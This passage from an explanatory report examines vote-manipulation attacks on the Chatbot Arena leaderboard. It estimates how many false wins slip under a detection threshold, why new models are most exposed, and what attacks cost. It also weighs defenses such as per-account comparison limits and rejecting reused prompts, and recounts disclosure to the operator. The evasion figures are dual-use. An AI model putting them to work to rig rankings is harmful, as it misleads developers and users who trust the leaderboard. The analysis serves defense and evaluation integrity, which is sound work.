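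The square-root law implies that some manipulation would still go undetected. If the alarm is set at four standard deviations and the honest win rate is known to be one half, an attacker could hide about 460 extra wins in 53,000 comparisons, which would raise the model's rating by about six points. With only 1,000 comparisons, the attacker could hide a rating gain of about 44 points.

New models are the hardest to protect because they have no baseline of honest votes, so a test for change cannot detect false votes that arrive at a steady rate from the first comparison. The site may also show new models more often, which makes them easier for an attacker to find.

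### What defenses cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

(number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of learning to recognize the target.

An action is a vote or a comparison. Without defenses, an attacker needs only one account, and actions cost almost nothing. The remaining cost was at most $440 in the experiments.

Limiting how many comparisons each account can make may be more effective than testing its votes. In the example, the target appears in about one comparison in 65, so an attacker who votes only for the target needs about 195,000 comparisons to cast 3,000 votes. With 500 accounts, each account needs 390 comparisons, while users in the data of Huang and colleagues cast an average of 3.5 votes. A limit of 50 comparisons per account would force the attacker to use 3,900 accounts. Each account would then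 vote for the target less than once on average, so a test of individual users would have almost nothing to detect.

Another option is to reject prompts that someone has already used. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost the attacker about $2.20 more per action, because the attacker would have to learn to recognize the target's answers to each new prompt. For 195,000 comparisons, that would add about $429,000. But a developer promoting its own model might recognize the answers without this expense. Voting on every pair would also reduce the number of comparisons needed.

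### Simulations and the live site

All the rank changes reported in these studies come from simulations. Huang and colleagues told the operator about the weakness in August 2024 and then worked with its staff on defenses. The site already had bot protection, usage limits and a test for malicious users, and was adding logins and more bot checks. Their paper includes a statement from Chatbot Arena that it was not aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

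Later studies do not measure the effect of an attack on the live site. *InterPol* (2026) simulates attacks on about 140,000 votes and explicitly does not estimate the cost on a live platform. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to change live rankings, and their main results assume that attackers can identify the models. Min and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify models from answers obtained through the live site. It identified between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers from three models, which shows that anonymity offers limited protection but not that false votes would pass the site's filters.

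An anonymous forum user claimed to have manipulated the live rankings and profited by betting on them. The operator disputed that such an attack would work. The claim is unreliable evidence that manipulation succeeded. The lack of confirmed cases is also weak evidence that none has occurred, because votes spread over many accounts are hard to detect. Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check how it calculates the ratings, but not every vote.
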